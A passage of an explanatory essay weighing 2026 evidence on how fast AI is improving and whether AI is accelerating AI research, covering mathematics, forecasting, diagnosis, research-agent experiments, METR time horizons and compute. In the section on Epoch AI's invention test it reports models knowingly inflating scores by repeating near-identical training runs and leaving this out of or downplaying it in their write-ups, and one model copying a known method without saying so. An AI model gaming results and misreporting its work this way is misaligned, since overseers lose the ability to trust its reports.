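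These results show no slowdown at the level of the best mathematicians. In little more than a year, AI went from making small improvements that an expert could have made to solving problems that no one had been able to solve. The effect on the world is less clear. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He had no doubt that some uses would follow if people understood the new ideas, or let AI understand and apply them instead.

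### Forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI systems with professional forecasters on the same questions. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points in spring 2025. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a 20-point gap means that the professionals gave about 1.22 times as much probability to what actually happened as the bots did, while a 0.26-point gap means about 1.003 times as much.

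The bots may have tied the professionals on their way to passing them, or they may have stalled at the human level. Or both teams may be close to the limit that chance sets on any forecaster's accuracy, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Luck also hides real differences between forecasters. Suppose some events each have a 70 percent chance of happening, and one forecaster gives them 70 percent while another gives them 60. The first scores about 2 points more per question on average, but that combines a lead of 15 points when the event happens with a deficit of 29 when it doesn't. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about 350 unrelated questions.

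The bots did not lead by several points in the summer, as they would have if they had kept gaining 20 points a year after the spring. This is a weak sign of levelling off. But AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before, though a single contest involves a lot of luck.

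More seasons would show whether the bots pull ahead. If they don't, researchers could average the two teams' forecasts. If the average reliably beat both teams, more accurate forecasts would be possible, so a limit set by chance would not explain the tie.

### Diagnosis and freelance work

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic AI system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians scored 47 percent.

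The gap is large, but generalists are not the best humans at rare diseases. A hospital would refer many of the hard cases to specialists, and a team of specialists might do much better than 36 percent. The study also compares the system with generalists at only one point in time, so it can't show whether the system's progress is slowing. It is good evidence that AI can outperform typical doctors at reasoning about written cases, but it doesn't test examining a patient.

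*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the agents' work was at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

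That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, but AI still falls short of the freelancer on most projects, so it is too early to see whether progress in this field will plateau near human level. The index's scores would level off at 100 percent even if ability kept improving, because an agent that always did slightly better than the freelancer would get the same score as one that always did vastly better.

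### Whether AI goes furthest where a machine can check the answer

AI is furthest ahead of people in chess and Go, where the rules determine who won, and in mathematics, where a program can check a proof. The best bots are level with professionals at forecasting, where there is a definite answer but it comes weeks or months later and depends a lot on chance. AI is still behind on freelance projects, which people have to judge. This is the order one would expect if trial and error against a reliable check takes AI beyond what it learns from human data.

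eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a version of this argument from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry. He applauded the August results, but pointed out that cancer research, military strategy and most real decisions offer neither such checks nor endless artificial practice problems. OpenAI researchers made a similar point to Scientific American when they discussed the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They expected the tasks that matter for general intelligence to be harder to judge as correct.

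Half a dozen fields are too few to establish the pattern, and there are other explanations for it. Companies may have put most effort into mathematics and programming because progress there is easy to demonstrate. The order also partly reflects what people can measure, since human judges may not notice when work goes beyond what they understand. A perfect way to check results doesn't guarantee fast progress either, since chess has one and still took 49 years.

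Mathematics allows a fairer comparison because only some parts of it can be checked mechanically. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that it is clear, well cited or worth having. AI pulled ahead on correctness, while human mathematicians organised to rewrite OpenAI's papers and nobody could read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This fits the pattern, and companies didn't neglect mathematics, so neglect of the field can't explain the difference. They may have neglected exposition, though, and the five-page paper in December suggests that AI proofs can be readable.

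The freelance results are the main evidence against a strong version of the pattern. No program can check whether a client would be happy with a design, yet scores rose sixteenfold in a year. Either skill must be carrying over from checkable tasks, or training on human judgements must work well enough to bring AI close to professional level. Neither explanation shows that AI would improve beyond the best professionals.

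If the pattern holds, AI may stay near the level of the best humans at choosing research directions or running a company. In medicine and much of biology, where ideas can be tested against reality, but slowly, AI would probably still pass the best humans, though later than in mathematics.

In some of these fields, researchers can check AI's answers more easily by testing it on old cases with the solutions hidden, as Microsoft's study did. This works only for questions that someone has already answered. It can show that AI beats individual doctors, but not whether AI would find a diagnosis that the whole profession had missed.

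## Experiments in which AI does AI research

AI research includes work that a program can check, such as raising a model's score on a test, and work that it can't, such as choosing which question to ask. In 2026 several teams gave AI agents both kinds of work and compared their results with those of human researchers. AI systems would have to do both well to build stronger successors, and the growth models assume that they can.

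### Choosing experiments

A company has only so many chips, so a researcher who learns more from each experiment helps as much as extra chips would. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill in 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. They wrote eight new tasks, such as choosing training text for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The tested model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

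For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. These experts had the same coding agent and limits, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the best expert took 40 hours to reach a score and a model took 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 percent range from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, while the experts' cost $9,123 including salary.

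The efficiency multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final score, regardless of how many hours they take, has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Efficiency can rise much faster than the final score because scores flatten as a run goes on. Suppose an expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, and a model is always 0.1 ahead. The model reaches 1.0 in 20 hours instead of 40, so it is twice as efficient, but its score after 40 hours is 1.1, only 10 percent better. Efficiency matters more to a company that is short of chips, but the final score is probably the better guide to how far beyond human experts AI will get.

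*TasteVal* also includes a small, direct test of whether thinking can replace computing power, a question Whitfill and Wu tried to answer from company spending. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, instead of sitting idle. It became 1.38 times as efficient with chip time, but the range was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The whole attempt cost 53 percent more.

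Every task came with a quick, reliable score, which real AI research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts never tried the versions with hidden scores, which would probably have slowed them too. Models were also worse than experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much identical runs differed and then ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely ran an experiment twice.

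### Searching for better training methods

Agents also did well at finding ways to make models behave better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner picked ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability. The agents never saw the test questions.

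For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved results on another test they had not known about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven failures, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who spent up to eight hours on them. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

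The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how they scored, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and Chen and colleagues reported the best. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both helped and passed the check on general ability. The human researchers would surely have done better if they could have seen their scores and tried again.

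But a lack of good starting ideas doesn't seem to have held the agents back. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human researchers' ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents mostly reused published techniques. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods followed one earlier paper. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64. The human ideas scored 36. The more novel methods did as well or better on the tests the agents were optimising. On a broader audit of behaviour, they did much better for one failure and worse for another.

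An earlier experiment had a similar result on a harder problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that their agents outperformed human researchers. On their scale, a score of 1 means the strong model performs as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic, nine agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of research, at a cost of about $18,000.

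The AI company Prime Intellect gave agents a contest that people had already worked on, training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the record-holders' methods. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 were far better than the other models at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results. No agent came up with a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones.

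### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested invention more directly, by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for a new way to continue training a language model after it has learned from text. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. The study compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique invented by people in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for either model to have learned about it.

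On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower, and part of its score came from repeating runs. With equal training time and the repeats excluded, Sol achieved 15 percent, apparently by copying older methods it already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described the repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned these runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. A company that used such agents would have to pay people to check everything they reported.

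The results from newer models are harder to interpret, because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without saying so, and it searched the code for the name "SDPO" while it worked. Astra may have outscored Sol by remembering more rather than by being more inventive. Any test of this kind will have the same problem once the answer is public, so researchers need a new human discovery for each generation of models. The new discovery may be easier or harder to match than the old one, which makes progress difficult to track.

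The newer results show that knowing the answer was not enough. Fable 5.1 tried to use SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. In another trial, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and the model still fell short of the original result.

The test covers only one invention, and its standard is demanding. A published method is one of the few that worked among the many that teams tried, while each model had one project. A typical human researcher with the same 3,000 hours might not have matched SDPO either.

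### Answering an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new tables of data differ from those a model is used to. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each question, with $3,000 of credit to run the model, chips for experiments, and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would grade conference submissions.

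The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly all the technical problems they met. Their first hypotheses resembled the original researchers', but they tested these on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were disappointing, and ended up with weaker claims. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both stopped with more than half of their thinking budget unused.

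A separate AI reviewer read the drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It made many of the objections that human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. If AI can recognise bad research better than it can do good research, companies could use it as the checker in trial-and-error training. The reviewer would have to be able to tell good papers from bad ones, however. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it was judging quality or would have rejected any paper.

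Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan have also long been sceptical of claims about what AI can do. But the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures. Before the experiments, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The collaborators gave the agents a median 30 percent chance of at least a weak acceptance, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

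### Judging which ideas are worth pursuing

Before any of this work, someone has to choose a research direction. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five and the researchers were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would pick the preferred proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model tested, Fable 5, picked it 60 percent of the time.

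Guessing would score 50 percent on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 points because there are only 92 pairs. Even Fable 5 scored only about two standard deviations above that. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. This is weak evidence that a model can be good at carrying out tasks without being good at judging proposals.

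The researchers themselves agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before discussing the proposals, and the 77 percent figure applies only to the clearest cases. When two good researchers disagree about a close case, it is unclear what a model should learn from either of them.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) covers far more proposals, over 90,000, in four areas of AI research, including code generation and automated research. It compares them with the papers human researchers published in the same areas in 2026, and the models fell well short of them. They were fairly good at finding the general directions a field was working on, but worse at turning these into the specific approaches researchers went on to pursue.

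Both tests give higher scores to models that agree with people. A model with much better judgement than everyone in its field would often disagree with them and score poorly, so these tests can show that AI judgement is worse than human judgement but not that it is much better. *TasteVal* avoids this problem by using the outcome of the experiments as the standard, but it can do so only because Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the problems.

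### Why some results are strong and others weak

The results can't conflict only because some teams used better models. Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents that beat 28 safety researchers and the agents whose papers the reviewers rejected. Fable 5 was among the best models in Prime Intellect's contest but gained nothing in Epoch AI's test.

Quick, reliable feedback explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues' agents could score a method after half an hour of training and build on whatever worked. An agent with an open question had to decide what would count as an answer and when to give up on an approach. Multipliers also fell when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, which is consistent with this explanation.

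A lack of feedback can't explain Epoch AI's result, since Sol and Fable 5 knew what they had to improve and could measure it. They needed a new method. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the final solutions in their experiments by originality. None contained a component missing from the published literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. But the human experts' solutions didn't either. Most people also combine known parts when they have 40 hours on one chip, and the best models now do this more efficiently than experts on such tasks.

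How much this limits self-improvement depends on how much of AI progress comes from new ideas. If most of it comes from tuning and combining known methods, agents could greatly speed up progress without inventing anything. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the rapid gains in efficiency may slow if further gains require deeper ideas.

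The weakness may also be temporary. OpenAI's model produced new arguments in mathematics in October, and it was newer than nearly all the models in these experiments. But an agent needs more compute to test a new training method than to check a proof, because it has to train a model each time.

### One round of improvement and a sustained loop

In almost all of these experiments, a strong model improved a much weaker one, which is only one round of improvement. Recursive self-improvement would require a sustained loop in which each improved model carries out the next round. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes the current position as partial automation, in which AI systems test some of their own ideas but people still set priorities and judge the results.

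Companies have reported single rounds of development that come closer to AI improving AI. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. But Luna is less capable than Sol, so it would be a worse choice to carry out the next round.

Chen and colleagues tested the more relevant case, in which a weaker model tries to improve a slightly stronger one. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. With the best set, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the released model. That set had only about 2,400 examples, while published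 methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands. Sonnet was improving the model's behaviour, so the experiment does not show that it could have made Opus better at research.

Other researchers have run many rounds, but on the software around a model instead of the model itself. The best-known example is Jenny Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine. It starts with a coding agent made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent rewrites this code, and the system tests each new version on programming problems. Versions that work go into an archive, and later versions can branch from any of them. Over 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench problems that the best agent solved rose from 20 to 50 percent.

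AIDE2, a system the company Weco built in 2026, changes the tools and instructions of an AI agent that runs research experiments. It tries the changes on separate tests and keeps the ones that score better. Kirgis and colleagues list it among the experiments in which AI has beaten human experts at a task with a clear score.

These systems improve the software that makes the improvements, but the language model inside it stays the same. Better tools can bring out abilities the model already has, but at some point there should be little left to bring out. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 percentage points in 80 rounds, but that total doesn't show whether the gains shrank in later rounds.

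When a single agent searches for improvements over a long run, its gains shrink, but newer models keep finding them for longer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent edit the training code of a small language model for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes, and about 20 of them helped, making training about 11 percent faster in total. In *TasteVal*, 21 percent of GPT-5's runs still improved in the last 10 of their 40 hours, compared with 43 percent of Fable 5.1's. This difference is an encouraging sign for a loop in which each generation of AI helps build the next, because each generation would be better at finding improvements.

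No published experiment has followed several full generations, with each model training a more capable successor that then takes over the research. Training even one leading model takes months and a great deal of money. Three generations would give only two gains to compare, and researchers would have to hold the number of chips and the amount of human help constant to know where the gains came from. They would also need much more precise measurements, because the range for Opus 5.5's multiplier spans nearly a factor of four, mostly because results differ widely between tasks. Using the same tasks for every generation would cancel some of that error, but with so few tasks, gains that halved from one generation to the next could still look steady.

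## Records from AI companies and trends in measured ability

Leading AI companies already use each new model to help build the next one, so their records come closer to showing a sustained loop of AI improving AI than any published experiment does. But the companies don't hold the number of chips or the amount of human help constant, and they decide what to publish.

### Code and progress at Anthropic

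Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That is a large change in how the company works, but it measures the amount of code, not what the code achieves. When code takes less effort to write, engineers ask for tools, tests and one-off analyses that they would not have bothered with before, and these increase the amount of code far more than they speed up research. Writing code is also only part of research. If it takes 40 percent of a researcher's time, doing it eight times faster makes the researcher about 1.5 times as fast overall, and the experiments still need chips.

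The models' rate of improvement is a better measure. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary in Mowshowitz's newsletter, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

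Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for the models to improve twice as fast:

1. Ability grows because companies use more computing power in training and because they find better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must supply all the extra growth, so they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (This is the right range if algorithms used to supply between half and two thirds of the growth.)
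2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must rise by the square of the speed-up. Cotra widens the range in the first step to 2 to 3, and gets 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's final guess is about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

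Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. An eightfold increase in code is therefore compatible with a doubling in the pace of progress.

If the doubling is real, it is also evidence about whether thinking can replace computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that it rules out the strongest bottleneck views, because labour sped up while the growth of computing power did not. If labour and experiments carry equal weight, the formula from the growth models allows algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast only if σ is at least 0.57. But 0.57 is still well below 1, so a shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration later. Davidson has moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion and still thinks either outcome is possible.

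The acceleration may be partly a one-off jump. Mowshowitz grants that, based on released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's larger Mythos models caused a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Including unreleased models makes that harder to argue and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fits quite well. A jump that came from building a bigger model would be little evidence that AI is speeding up research.

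### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates varied by kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, OpenAI's figures in September showed agents doing about three days' work for every day a human researcher worked.

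These tasks are better evidence than most benchmarks because somebody needed them done, but researchers didn't assign them at random. Researchers learn what agents are good at and hand over more of it, which raises the success rate even if the models stay the same. Agents would succeed at 52 percent of tasks if half were monitoring and half were serving code, but at only 38.5 percent if a quarter were monitoring and three quarters were serving code. Researchers may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the gains. A change in the mix of tasks probably can't explain a doubling in seven months on its own, but the 46 percent success rate is weak evidence of how well agents do at any particular kind of research.

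### METR's time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, introduced the measure and found, using mostly software tasks, that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

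The trend has since become steeper. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Genius-level AI has to work alone for days or weeks, and 27 hours is more than three working days. At the same pace, models would reach a 40-hour week in about two months and a working month in about nine.

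METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by no more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons also depend on METR's own modelling choices. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that fixing one mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

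Equal multiples of task length are also not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent trend more impressive, because the leading models had passed this easier range by March 2025.

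The new METR tests also include work that a program can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is ordinary work for an AI researcher, so a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks doesn't mean a model can do 27 hours of a researcher's job.

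Ramez Naam, a critic of the trend, tried to measure that difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares extrapolations of METR's trend with records that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. He uses a stricter horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's records imply and 41 times as long as Google's records imply. His ratios for September's best models imply that OpenAI's real horizon was about 12 minutes.

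Agents can fail at a fifth of twelve-minute tasks and still complete nearly half of those that take two to four hours if success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. Some failures on short tasks may have little to do with ability, since real requests can be vague, lack a file or ask for something impossible. Naam's ratios therefore probably overstate how far the trend exaggerates what models can do. They are a better guide to how much a researcher can leave to an agent without checking, which a company needs to know before it removes people from the process.

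Epoch AI found something similar with its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the organisation's normal business. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its own index.

### A curve that turned in 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau fits METR's data at least as well as continued exponential growth does. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to one released in November 2025. Such a curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its turning point, and then flattens. They found that the turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

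Later data contradict this curve. An S-curve of this kind is at half its final height at the turning point, so the fit implies a ceiling of twice the horizon at that time. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) lists METR's horizons from around then as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The ceiling should then be between about three hours and three hours 40 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of about five hours in January 2026, before the paper came out. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very rough, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the bottom of the range is above the ceiling.

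Ge and colleagues' method made an early turning point likely because it minimised the error in the horizons themselves. A miss of half an hour on a recent model therefore counted far more than a miss of half a minute on an old one, and the newest few models largely determined the curve's shape. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives each doubling equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between the two fits isn't fair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to draw them.

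They also proposed a second, better-argued model, which treats ability as the product of two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for reasoning training, which teaches models to work through a problem before answering. The basic curve reached its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to reach its own in June 2026. This model matches METR's original trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

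Four months is a short time to see a plateau, but the horizons are well past both forecasts. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought the best models to about 10 hours by November 2026, and METR found 27 hours. If METR's figure were too high by the full factor of 2.3, the horizon would still be nearly 12 hours.

The mathematics behind the second model is still relevant because Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with staggered turning points keeps growing quickly until the last one turns, then levels off. A smooth exponential trend would therefore appear whether or not a plateau was coming. The trend would continue as long as researchers kept finding advances as useful as reasoning, and a curve fitted to past horizons can't show whether they will.

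Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some support to the idea that reasoning was such a technique. In April, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted the later part. Progress on three of the measures had sped up since 2023. The best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Epoch did not test an S-curve. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, in which models get only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools. Epoch suspects that companies had not focused their training on that kind of problem, and warns that the acceleration may be limited to fields such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

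### Better algorithms or more computing power

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train. Kaplan says public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

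An outside estimate supports this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the rate that Genewein and colleagues assumed. At that rate, a company that trained a model with the same number of operations a year later would get a result that previously took about six times as many.

If ideas matter this much, a population of AI researchers could keep improving models for some time on a fixed stock of chips, as a software intelligence explosion requires. However, the size of the final training run does not show how much computing power went into the experiments that made it efficient. A company might run thousands of trials to find the recipe for one small run. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Outsiders who overestimated the size of training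 runs would also have attributed some algorithmic progress to chips, so estimates of r that rely on their figures may be too low.

### How many agents the chips could run

The stock of AI chips limits how many genius-level AIs could run when they first appear. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity of all chips sold so far to run AI agents has grown faster, by an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better suited to running agents. Epoch expects that growth to slow.

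The number of agents also depends on how much computing power each one needs. Chan and colleagues' figure of 20 million researchers on OpenAI's chips assumes that expert-level AI needs no more computing power than current systems and that each researcher works at human speed. The AI geniuses Amodei describes think 10 to 100 times faster than humans, so the same chips would run 2 million copies at ten times human speed, or 200,000 at a hundred times. If genius-level AI also needed ten times as much computing power for the same amount of thinking, the chips would run a tenth as many copies. Growth of 4.6-fold a year would make up for that in about 18 months, and growth of 2.5-fold a year in about two and a half years.

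These numbers assume that OpenAI stops serving customers, which would also stop its income. The population would start smaller and grow with the stock of chips, unless better software let each chip run more copies. After three years, growth of 2.5-fold a year would give about 16 times as many agents, and growth of 4.6-fold a year about 97 times as many.

### The companies as their own witnesses

Almost all the evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research comes from companies that have a stake in how it looks. Anthropic, which had recently sold shares to the public, told investors in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra thinks it already has. Rapid progress attracts investors but also invites regulation, so it isn't obvious whether a company would want to overstate or understate its figures.

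METR's assessment was meant to get around this problem but only partly did. Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers can see METR's conclusions but can't check its reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI rather than, say, to a better training method that people found. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and contrasts them with what OpenAI publishes. The evidence still carries some weight because it surprised the people who saw it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt, who didn't write the report, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

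Independent measurement is also getting harder. METR used to run randomised trials that compared how long software developers took with and without AI. Its first trial found that the AI of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, while newer data suggest a material speed-up. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the method is no longer reliable. Some developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to speed up their work, so the trial probably missed much of the benefit. Others run several agents at once, so the time they spend on any one task means little.

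### Past the top of the scale

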